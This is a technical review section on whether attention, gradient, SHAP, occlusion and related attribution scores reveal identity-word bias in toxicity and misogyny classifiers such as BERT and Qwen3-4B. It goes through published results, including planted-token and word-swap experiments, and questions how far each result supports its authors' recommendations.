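A method can pass these tests and still be wrong about the identity word. Suppose a 30-token comment mentions a Muslim neighbour and calls him an idiot, and the classifier's decision depends almost entirely on "idiot". The top 20% is six tokens. A random set of six includes "idiot" a fifth of the time, so any method that ranks "idiot" among its top six will have a win rate of about 80% or more, wherever it ranks "Muslim".

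Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores would leave every result unchanged but turn a score of 0.4 on "Muslim" into 0.16. Sensitive token reliance depends on the size of the score, and an audit compares that reliance across comments. Huang and Chan's test uses the sizes within a text but rescales them to the same average in every text. None of these results shows that a score of 0.4 in one comment means more reliance than a score of 0.2 in another.

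For a single token, comprehensiveness is $f(x) - f(x \setminus \text{token})$, which is the occlusion score. Checking an attention or gradient score for "Muslim" by comprehensiveness therefore compares it with occlusion, so the auditor could simply report occlusion. To judge whether the drop in $f$ is large, the auditor can remove each of the other tokens in turn and see where "Muslim" ranks, then repeat the test by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. If "Muslim" ranks near the top both times, that is fairly good evidence that the classifier uses the word in this comment. To test whether the classifier would treat "Christian" differently, the auditor needs to substitute it for "Muslim" and compare the outputs.

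Good average results on film reviews may not carry over to identity words either. Words like "gorgeous" are direct evidence of the class, while an identity word may have a smaller effect that depends on its context. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness and bias detection on the same classifiers and found that how faithful an explanation was did not predict how well it detected bias. To test the score on an identity word more directly, researchers need a classifier whose dependence on that word they already know, usually because they planted it.

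## Do the methods point to the identity word when the bias is already known?

Some methods do, but the result depends on the model and on how researchers combine a token's scores into one number. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient nearly always ranks a planted word first, while the mean of the same gradient does so less than half the time. SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion both singled out "woman" in a compliment that a classifier had mislabeled as misogynistic. Researchers have tested attention less often in this way, and in a recurrent network it gave planted words little more weight than expected by chance.

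### Attention as evidence of gender bias

Some researchers have treated attention weights as direct evidence of bias. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They trained one classifier, a recurrent network with a single attention layer, once on the full text and once after deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his".

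Both versions were biased. The more women there were in an occupation, the better the network recognised its female members compared with its male ones. The correlation was 0.82 when the gender words were included and 0.74 when they were not.

To find out which words still revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a similar network to predict gender from the shortened biographies. It was 68% accurate. They then added up its attention weights for each word, and "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. In the occupation classifier, "women" had larger weights in every occupation when the explicit gender words were missing. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier used such words as proxies for gender.

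That is plausible, but the weights are weak evidence for it. They always sum to 1, so deleting some words raises the weights of the rest even if the network treats them as before. If "she" and "her" held a fifth of the weight, deleting them would multiply every other weight by 1.25. The researchers also noted that "women" had non-zero weights in occupations with little or no gap, and inferred that a classifier can use gender without producing a gap. The inference may be right, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a non-zero weight doesn't show that the classifier used the word.

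A swap test on the same network gives firmer evidence. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% of biographies. This shows that the network used explicit gender words, but it doesn't show that the network used "women" as a proxy when those words were missing. Deleting "women" and running the classifier again would have tested that.

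### "You are a smart woman"

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods with the effect of deleting each word. They fine-tuned BERT to detect misogyny on 4,000 English tweets, and an Italian BERT on 5,000 Italian tweets. The English classifier scored 69 out of 100 and the Italian one 80, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

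The English classifier wrongly marks "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowers the predicted probability of misogyny by 0.48, while removing any other word changes it by about 0.01 at most. The same classifier gives "Ann is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.53 and "David is in the kitchen" 0.14, so changing the name changes whether it flags the sentence.

| | "woman" | "smart" | "Ann" | "David" |
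|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| Sampling-and-occlusion | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| Change in probability when removed | −0.48 | +0.01 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion clearly pick out "woman". The gradient also ranks it first, but barely ahead of "smart", and all its scores are positive.

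Integrated gradients give "woman" a negative score, which suggests that the word made the sentence look less misogynous to the classifier. The choice of baseline may explain this. The scores for the five words sum to −0.63, and by completeness this sum should have the same sign as the output for the sentence minus the output for the baseline. If the calculation was accurate, the classifier rated the baseline as more misogynous than a sentence it had already flagged, which makes the baseline a poor representation of the absence of information.

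The scores for "David" are also misleading. The classifier gives "is in the kitchen" a score of about 0.13 without a name, almost the same as with "David", so nearly all of the difference between the "David" and "Ann" sentences comes from "Ann". But SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion score "David" as if it made the sentence look harmless about as strongly as "Ann" makes it look misogynous. Attanasio and colleagues divided each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values, so each score is a share of a total. A score of −0.29 can be a large share of a small total, and an auditor who compares such scores across sentences may overrate a word that has little effect.

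The two better methods, SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion, also made mistakes on other sentences. One Italian example begins with a vulgar two-word exclamation and continues with a crude remark about a woman. The classifier gave it a 0.03 probability of misogyny, which was far too low. Removing the first word of the exclamation raised the probability by 0.95, and removing the second raised it by 0.80. SHAP scored the two words −0.69 and −0.01, and sampling-and-occlusion scored them −0.56 and −0.07. Both methods therefore showed the first word's influence but almost none of the second's.

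Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion for misogyny classifiers. Their examples support this for "woman" and "Ann", but they discuss only a handful of sentences, some of which they wrote themselves, and they decided which explanations were plausible. For one slur, they also checked the whole test set, which gives much better evidence of a general problem than highlighted examples do. The false positive rate was 0.93 among tweets containing the slur and 0.49 overall.

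### Attention maps of the same sentence

Attanasio and colleagues also examined attention for "You are a smart woman" and found no consistent pattern. One head in layer 3 put a lot of weight on "a", but another head in the same layer did not. In layer 10, the weights concentrated on "smart" and "woman".

They tried two alternatives to the original attention maps. Effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on a layer's output, produced similar maps. Hidden token attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each later vector, produced different ones. They concluded that attention does not measure a word's contribution even within a single layer and head, and advised against using it to explain BERT-based misogyny classifiers.

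This verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper shows maps from four of BERT's 144 heads for one English and one Italian sentence, and the researchers judged them by eye. It reports no attention score for "woman" to compare with SHAP's 0.78, although averaging the last layer's CLS row over the heads would have produced one. It also leaves out rollout and flow, which Wang and colleagues later included in a much larger comparison. The maps do show that an auditor who looks at one head can reach almost any conclusion.

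### Planting the decisive word

Deleting a word doesn't always show whether it mattered, because another word may be enough for the same decision. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training classifiers whose decisive words they knew in advance.

They started with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions and set the labels according to one of three rules:

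- **Single token:** one token always means class 0 and another always means class 1, whatever the rest of the text says.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the class.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and a recurrent network on each mixture, then tested them on new texts with planted tokens. Every model was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so the label could not have been inferred from the other words. Together, these results show that the models trained on the mixtures relied on the planted tokens.

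A faithful method should rank those tokens first. The researchers measured precision, the share of the top places that planted tokens occupied, counting one place for a single token and two for the other rules. These are the results for the toxicity data:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent, single token | Recurrent, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
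| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The best method for one architecture can be among the worst for the other. On BERT, the L2 gradient scored at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, but on the recurrent network it often found only one of two planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

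How the scores were aggregated mattered as much as the choice of method. The single planted token in BERT's toxic and non-toxic comments had an average rank of 1 with the L2 norm and 48 with the mean. An auditor who used the mean and read only the top few words would usually have missed it.

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as input times gradient to two decimal places. One possible reason is that BERT rescales embeddings to a standard size before its first layer, so shrinking them towards zero may change little along most of the path. A baseline of mask tokens raised the precision for single tokens from 0.41 to 0.69, still far below that of the L2 gradient.

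Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 gradient for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, whereas Attanasio and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable. Their results conflict less than their recommendations, because the gradient ranked the gendered word first in both of Attanasio's flagged sentences, which is all the planted-token test requires. Attanasio and colleagues also wanted signed scores and a clear gap between important and unimportant words, and the gradient provided neither.

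A planted token always determines the label, so it is easier for the methods to find than most identity words. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, in which a method ranks an identity word first although the classifier ignores it. This is a real risk because Kamp and colleagues found that the plain gradient gives higher scores to certain positions even when a model has learned nothing. Each result also comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

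### Does attention find a planted word?

Although their recurrent network had an attention layer, Bastings and colleagues left its weights out of the comparison, citing earlier evidence that attention is a weak guide to predictions.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention in a recurrent network. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Nothing else in the text predicted the label, so a network that was right over 97% of the time had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over eleven trained copies was 10.3%.

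In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. The other half also used a single article throughout, but the researchers chose it at random. When the second half was the informative one, its articles got 12% of the attention on average, and the random articles in the first half got about 13%. Each group made up roughly 4% of the words. Attention favoured articles, but it didn't distinguish the informative ones from the random ones.

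The likely reason is that the network mixes information between words before the attention layer, as in Jain and Wallace's tests. The vector for "beer" can include the information that "the" came before it, so the network can also get the answer by attending to "beer". The same could happen with "Muslim" in a recurrent toxicity filter. BERT mixes information between words differently, so the result may not apply to it.

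In GPT-2, attention pointed to a planted word, most clearly in one attention head. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, yet accuracy fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers put the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews.

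To find the parts of the model responsible for the bias, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output for the same review containing a random name, then measured how far the model's preference between the two labels moved. One head in the last layer had by far the largest effect, and it also gave planted names more attention than random names. Averaging over all heads would dilute this signal. The researchers needed the replacement test because they could not have determined which head to trust from the attention weights alone.

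Attention was also only part of the mechanism, since the heads used information about the name from the feed-forward networks in earlier layers, especially the first. When Eshuijs and colleagues transferred only the activity of the first feed-forward network and the key heads from the "negative" actor to a random name, they reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews.

### When the decisive words are "she" and "he"

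Made-up tokens and articles carry no social meaning, and BERT may process gender words differently because it has already learned a lot about them. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) therefore built *GECOBench*, a test that uses gender words. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, for example by changing "she" and "her" to "he" and "his". BERT had to tell the versions apart, and only the gendered words could distinguish them because the rest of each sentence stayed the same.

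The researchers measured what share of a method's total score fell on those words. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, and LIME and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP were also near the top. But when only the words for the sentence's subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of their total score on the right words. The comparison did not include attention.

Integrated gradients had done badly in both Bastings's and Attanasio's tests. Some of the difference may come from how the studies measured success, because a method can give several gendered words a good share of its score without ranking any one of them first. The studies also used different words and tasks, and none of them isolates the cause. A good result for integrated gradients on one BERT classifier therefore gives an auditor little reason to trust them on another.

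*GECOBench* also shows how hard it is to know which words a pretrained model uses. The benchmark establishes which words are informative in the data, but a model can use others. In the female version of one sentence, input times gradient gave a high score to "Bella" in a fully fine-tuned BERT. The name is the same in every version, so it doesn't help identify the correct label, and the benchmark would count the high score as an error. But BERT may have learned to connect "Bella" with women during pretraining, in which case the score would be faithful.

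This matters even more for real moderation models, where nobody knows the decisive words in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments. The model classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic ones.

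SHAP usually concentrated its scores on a few words, while integrated gradients spread them more widely. One wrongly flagged comment mocked "Lady" Hillary for "looking down on us poor, deplorable masses", and SHAP attributed the flag mainly to isolated trigger words. In a comment that the model correctly rated as harmless, integrated gradients gave the three highest scores to "away", "war" and "to".

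Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context. It could just as well be noise, given how often integrated gradients missed planted tokens in BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. The study can't settle this, because it discusses only a few comments and doesn't check the scores by deleting words. It shows that the choice of method changes what a moderator sees, but it doesn't test identity terms, so it can't show which method would reveal a bias.

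### Necessary words and sufficient words

Even when a score is correct, it can be unclear what kind of importance it measures. A good hate speech classifier needs the word "women" to label "I hate women" as hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But "women" alone should not be enough for it to label a sentence hateful. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single score with two, one for necessity and one for sufficiency.

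Let $a$ be the identity word at position $i$, $a'$ a replacement for it, and $c$ a text similar to the original. With $y$ for "hateful" and $y'$ for "not hateful", the two scores are

$$\mathrm{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted class, and the arrow means putting a word in that position. Necessity is the probability that replacing the identity word stops the classifier from labeling a text hateful. Sufficiency is the probability that putting the identity word into a similar harmless text makes the classifier label it hateful.

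To estimate necessity and sufficiency, Balkır and colleagues blank out groups of words and let a language model fill the gaps, producing about 100 altered texts per word. The blanked-out groups include the identity word when estimating necessity but not when estimating sufficiency. They trained the language model only on harmless comments so that it would not surround "Muslims" with hateful text, which can happen with sampling-and-occlusion.

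They applied the method to six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets labelled for either hate speech or abuse in general. For one classifier, "women" had a sufficiency of 0.30 in "These women disgust me so much", and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.00 when it replaced "women". The necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 in the sentence about women but only 0.20 in the one about Muslims, where the group word was enough for the classifier's prediction and the insult hardly mattered.

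Next they compared average scores in openly hateful sentences with mistakes on harmless ones, such as "I live with two Muslims" or "I love Muslims". The classifiers in this table have the names of their training datasets:

| Classifier | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | SHAP score of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
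| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The two lowest SHAP scores were nearly equal, although the classifier that scored 0.39 flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the one that scored 0.37 flagged 22%. Their sufficiency scores were much further apart, at 0.82 and 0.41. LIME did worse than SHAP. Its average score for "Muslims" was about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

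SHAP did better for "women". The three classifiers that flagged 2% of harmless sentences about women had SHAP scores of 0.36 or less, and the three that flagged 31% to 42% had scores of 0.42 or more. SHAP scores were therefore informative about bias in this test, but not enough to rely on for every group.

High necessity does not indicate bias in a hate speech classifier. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity for both groups, at 0.96 and 0.97, and it almost never misclassified abuse of individuals or objects as hate speech. The Founta abuse classifier had a necessity of only 0.54 for "women", and it flagged 37% of complaints about things such as cauliflower as abusive.

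Sufficiency has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it measures how often a classifier flags an identity word in mostly harmless text, which is very close to the mistake the researchers use to judge it. An auditor who can write harmless test sentences could count the mistakes directly and skip the explanation. Sufficiency is more useful when the auditor has only a flagged comment and wants to know whether the identity word alone would have been enough to get it flagged.

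## Which scores track unfair treatment across thousands of predictions?

On a fine-tuned BERT, attention weights track unfair treatment about as well as the best token scores. On Qwen3-4B, which was only prompted, not fine-tuned, they hardly track it, and L2 gradient scores do best. Both results come from Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who tested whether the predictions with high scores on identity words are also the ones that change most when another group's word replaces the original. Tests with planted words can't show this, because a real identity word often has a small effect that varies from comment to comment.

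### The experiment

Wang and colleagues selected comments about race (Black or white people), gender (women or men) and religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews) that had words for only a single group. They tested 11,000 comments from Civil Comments, with 2,000 per group for race and gender and 1,000 per group for religion, and another 3,000 from a collection called Jigsaw. Jigsaw is a weak check on Civil Comments because its comments come from the same platform's archive.

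The researchers fine-tuned two encoder-only models, BERT and RoBERTa. They also tested three decoder-only models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without training them for the task. The prompt for these models contained a description of toxicity, the comment and a yes-or-no question. The researchers also tried to reduce bias in each model, using six training methods for the encoders and three prompt changes for the decoders.

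The researchers left out models that reason in writing before answering, because the explanations attributed those models' answers mainly to the reasoning steps rather than the comment. The results may therefore not apply to moderation systems that use such models.

The explanations came from eleven methods in 16 variants. Gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift each have an L2 and a mean version, and occlusion has a signed and an unsigned version. The other six methods are attention, rollout, flow, KernelSHAP, DecompX (encoders only) and progressive inference (decoders only).

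For every comment, the researchers computed individual unfairness from swaps and sensitive token reliance from each explanation. They then sorted the comments into sets by predicted class $c$ and group $g$, and calculated the Pearson correlation $r_{c,g}$ between reliance and unfairness within each set. A Pearson correlation is 1 if two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The fairness correlation is the average size of these correlations:

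$$\mathrm{FC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|G|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{g \in G} \left| r_{c,g} \right|$$

Race has four sets (two classes for each of two groups) and religion has six. If the sets were combined, a method could get a high correlation just because toxic predictions had both higher scores and higher unfairness than non-toxic ones, even if it didn't distinguish fair from unfair predictions within either class.

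### Results for race

These are the fairness correlations for race on Civil Comments, with the ordinary fine-tuned BERT and the basic prompt for Qwen3-4B:

| Score | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
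| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Absolute occlusion | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not used |
| Progressive inference | not used | 0.025 |

On BERT, attention does as well as occlusion and better than every gradient score. Only absolute occlusion does better than attention. Attanasio and colleagues studied a handful of sentences and recommended nearly the opposite for BERT, which was to use SHAP and avoid attention. KernelSHAP may have done badly here because it sampled too few subsets of words. But the result for attention comes from thousands of comments, which are much better evidence than their few maps of single heads.

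On Qwen3-4B, the L2 gradient keeps about two thirds of the correlation it had on BERT, while occlusion keeps less than half and attention less than a quarter. Rollout nearly matched attention on BERT but loses almost all of its correlation on Qwen3-4B.

Wang and colleagues wrote their own code for the attention scores and don't specify which layers and heads the plain "attention" score uses. Layers can differ greatly, as they did in Abnar and Zuidema's verb model, so another choice of layer might give a very different result from the 0.62. An auditor who wants to rely on that figure should check the code first.

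### How strong is a correlation of 0.62?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. On BERT, attention accounts for about 38% of the variation in individual unfairness within a set. On Qwen3-4B, the L2 gradient accounts for about 10% and attention for 2%. These figures are approximate because they come from squaring the average correlation, not averaging the squared correlations. Even the best score on BERT leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a single high score is weak evidence that a particular prediction is unfair.

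A score that correlates only weakly with unfairness can still help an auditor decide which comments to check first. In a comparison with the model's own judgments of bias, Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 race predictions in half by L2 gradient score. The fairness correlation of this split was only 0.19, but average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half, so the top half contained 98% of the total.

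Both results are possible if unfairness is very unevenly spread. They imply a standard deviation of roughly 13 points around an average of 2.6, so most predictions barely move and a few move a great deal. A Pearson correlation then depends heavily on those few. A more useful measure for an audit would be the share of the most unfair predictions that fall in, say, the top 5% of a method's scores.

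Wang and colleagues also report that the correlations of the best methods were mostly statistically significant in all or all but one of the sets. Even weak correlations can meet this standard, since in a set of 1,000 comments any correlation above about 0.06 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Another problem with taking absolute values before averaging is that chance alone gives a positive result. With 1,000 comments in each of four sets, two unrelated quantities would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.025. Rollout, KernelSHAP and progressive inference did no better than that on Qwen3-4B. The average expected by chance is higher in smaller sets. The 600 religion comments from Jigsaw fall into six sets of 100 on average, for which unrelated quantities would give about 0.08.

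Absolute values also hide changes in the sign of a correlation. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.6 with unfairness among toxic predictions and −0.6 among non-toxic ones. Its fairness correlation is 0.6, but an auditor who reviewed the highest-scoring non-toxic predictions would tend to see the fairer ones. The auditor could start from the lowest scores instead, but would first need swap tests to find out where the correlation is negative. Reporting $r_{c,g}$ for each set would solve this.

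### Correlations with other causes

Occlusion has an advantage because it closely resembles the measure it has to predict. When there are two groups, both start from the probability for the original text, $f(x)$, and subtract the probability for a text without the original group word. If the original, masked and swapped versions differed only by random noise of equal size, absolute occlusion and individual unfairness would have a correlation of about 0.22, because both contain the noise in $f(x)$. Absolute occlusion's actual correlation on Qwen3-4B is close to that, at 0.26. Signed occlusion would have a correlation of about zero under the same assumption, so its 0.27 on Qwen3-4B suggests that occlusion detects more than noise. Its 0.62 on BERT is far too high for this kind of noise to explain.

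Gradient scores and individual unfairness also both depend on the classifier's confidence. Swapping the identity word changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the word's gradient is largest there too. The identity word's gradient score is therefore higher for less fair predictions, but the same is probably true of any other word in the comment, even "the".

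This assumes the gradients are of the probability, as Wang and colleagues' notation suggests. If they are, dividing each score by the total for its comment would remove the effect of confidence, because the slope multiplies every token's gradient equally. The researchers got their best results with raw scores, which is consistent with confidence producing part of the correlation. Confidence might also explain the split in Qwen3-4B's predictions, since the bottom half could consist mostly of confident answers that no single word can change.

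This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a list of comments to check, because an identity word is most likely to change the decision when the prediction is uncertain. It matters more if the auditor wants to say how the classifier uses the word "Muslim". One control would be to repeat the calculation with a randomly chosen neutral word from each comment. Only the amount by which the original correlation exceeds the neutral-word correlation would be evidence about the identity word.

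Attention weights don't depend on the slope of the output, but they tend to be lower in longer comments. Swapping one word probably also changes the output more in a short comment than in a long one. Part of attention's 0.62 could therefore come from comment length. Comparing only comments of similar length would test this.

### Other groups, models and tasks

Wang and colleagues report that occlusion and the L2 scores again had strong fairness correlations for gender and religion, for the Jigsaw comments, and for the other three models. That conclusion covers only occlusion and L2, so the contrast between attention on encoders and on decoders is best supported for race.

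How much unfairness there is to detect also varies a lot. These are the average values of individual unfairness on Jigsaw, in percentage points, before any attempt to reduce bias:

| Model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| RoBERTa | 2.55 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 2.39 | 3.00 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.05 | 2.31 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.31 | 3.47 | 5.52 |

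Gender is a poor test of the two encoders because swapping it changes their predictions by only about a third of a point on average. Gender swaps change the prompted models' predictions roughly six to twelve times as much.

Low correlations occurred mainly in models with little unfairness, such as those trained on swapped copies of the comments. Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters less in these models because they make fewer biased predictions. However, a low average can hide a few very unfair predictions. Average unfairness for race in the BERT trained this way was 0.50 points. That could mean every prediction moved by half a point, which would hardly affect anyone, or that 1% of predictions moved by 50 points while the rest stayed still. In the second case an auditor would want to find that 1%, and a low correlation suggests that the scores might not help.

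The paper's main charts show the versions of each model with the highest average unfairness, so they show the methods under fairly favourable conditions.

Two smaller checks were limited to decoder-only models. In the first, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets, half about men and half about women. Occlusion and L2 scores again had high correlations. (The chart's caption describes the bias as racial, which is probably a mistake.) The second check tested whether the results depend on how developers had trained the model to behave. It used a version of Llama3.2-3B trained only to predict text and a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to follow instructions but not to match human values. On race, some methods, including occlusion, still had consistently high correlations.

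These checks make it less likely that occlusion succeeds only on toxicity or with one style of training. They provide little evidence about the result for attention on encoders, which is more surprising and most needs repeating on another task.

### Why L2 scores beat means

The L2 version had a higher fairness correlation than the mean version for all four methods on both models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mean having a sign, unlike L2 and attention scores. The mean can therefore track unfairness only if the method correctly determines whether each word pushed the output towards the class or away from it.

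Dropping the sign from occlusion scores changed their correlation only from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen3-4B, which suggests that having a sign is not a problem in itself. Occlusion measures direction by running the classifier again, whereas averaging a gradient combines hundreds of positive and negative entries that largely cancel, so the result may be a poor guide to both direction and size.

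The mean scores on BERT partly support this. The correlation is only 0.06 for the plain gradient, whose mean has no obvious meaning, but 0.30 for input times gradient and 0.45 for integrated gradients, whose means are easier to interpret. However, DeepLift's scores should also add up to the change in the model's output from a reference input, and the correlation for its mean is only 0.06. The pattern disappears on Qwen3-4B, where the correlation for integrated gradients is 0.04.

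Taking the absolute value of each mean would help to decide between the explanations. If the plain gradient's correlation stayed near 0.06, the likely cause would be cancellation, but if it rose close to the L2 version's 0.50, the likely cause would be the sign of the means.

### Why a faithful explanation can miss bias

To compare faithfulness with bias detection, Wang and colleagues masked 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaged the resulting changes in probability. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate a more faithful explanation. These are some of the results for race on BERT, with the first two columns in percentage points:

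| Score | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 4.81 | 3.02 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Absolute occlusion | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

DecompX was the most faithful method on both measures, but it was worse at detecting bias than all three attention scores and all four L2 scores. Absolute occlusion had the highest fairness correlation but almost the lowest comprehensiveness.

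Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch between the faithfulness and fairness results. First, faithfulness tests evaluate the scores of all tokens, while the fairness correlation uses only the sensitive token's score, so DecompX could rank the insults in every comment perfectly and still give "Muslim" a noisy score. Second, faithfulness tests mask words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group's word with another's.

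The two versions of occlusion suggest a third reason. Both give a given token a score of the same size, but only one keeps the sign. Without the sign, words that count against the predicted class can rank as high as words that support it. Masking both kinds together lets their effects cancel, which would explain why comprehensiveness drops from 13.16 with the sign to 0.79 without it. Individual unfairness has no sign, so dropping the sign doesn't make occlusion scores worse at tracking it. Comprehensiveness therefore penalises attention and L2 scores for lacking a sign, which bias detection doesn't need.

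The researchers conclude that faithfulness has no clear relationship with bias detection and advise against using it to choose a method. Their figures support this for BERT, where the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation across the 15 scores is −0.04, but on Qwen3-4B it is 0.56. The two occlusion scores and the L2 scores have fairly high comprehensiveness on Qwen3-4B, and rollout has the lowest. One exception to the pattern is the mean of integrated gradients, which ranks third for comprehensiveness but has a fairness correlation of 0.04. The 0.56 is uncertain because it comes from only 15 scores, many of them closely related, but it is a reason not to dismiss faithfulness tests altogether for prompted models.

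### Why might attention fail on Qwen3-4B?

The cause is unknown, and the explanations below are hypotheses. A lack of unfairness to detect is an unlikely cause, because average individual unfairness for race on Civil Comments was similar in both models, at 3.17 points for BERT and 2.55 for Qwen3-4B.

The two models differ in training as well as architecture. BERT was fine-tuned on labelled comments and makes its final decision from a classification token used only for that purpose. Qwen3-4B was only prompted, and it was less accurate on the race comments (70% against 78%). Almost every method did worse on Qwen3-4B, including occlusion, which doesn't use the network's internal structure. Some of attention's decline may therefore come from the switch from fine-tuning to prompting. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same comments and repeating the test would show how much.

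If attention does well on BERT partly because tokens in short comments get higher average weights, the prompt would weaken that signal, because its fixed instructions and final question add roughly 50 tokens to every input. The average weight per token would then be 0.017 for a 10-token comment and 0.010 for a 50-token one, a 1.7-fold difference compared with a fivefold difference in BERT.

The question about toxicity comes after the comment, so the question's tokens can gather information from the comment in earlier layers. The last token can then attend to those tokens instead of to "Muslim". The identity word would then affect the answer while getting little direct attention from the last token, which produces the answer. BERT can also pass information indirectly, but its input contains no question for the information to pass through.

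**Attention sinks.** *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much weight each attention head puts on the start of the input in three models, including Qwen3-4B. It then removes one head at a time and tests the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing the heads that put the most weight on the start barely changes the results. An average over all heads would include many of these heads, which reveal little about how the model used the comment.

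A sink lowers the correlation only if its share of the weight varies between comments for reasons unrelated to fairness. If the first token took exactly 90% of the weight in every comment, the other weights would all be ten times smaller, which would not change the Pearson correlation.

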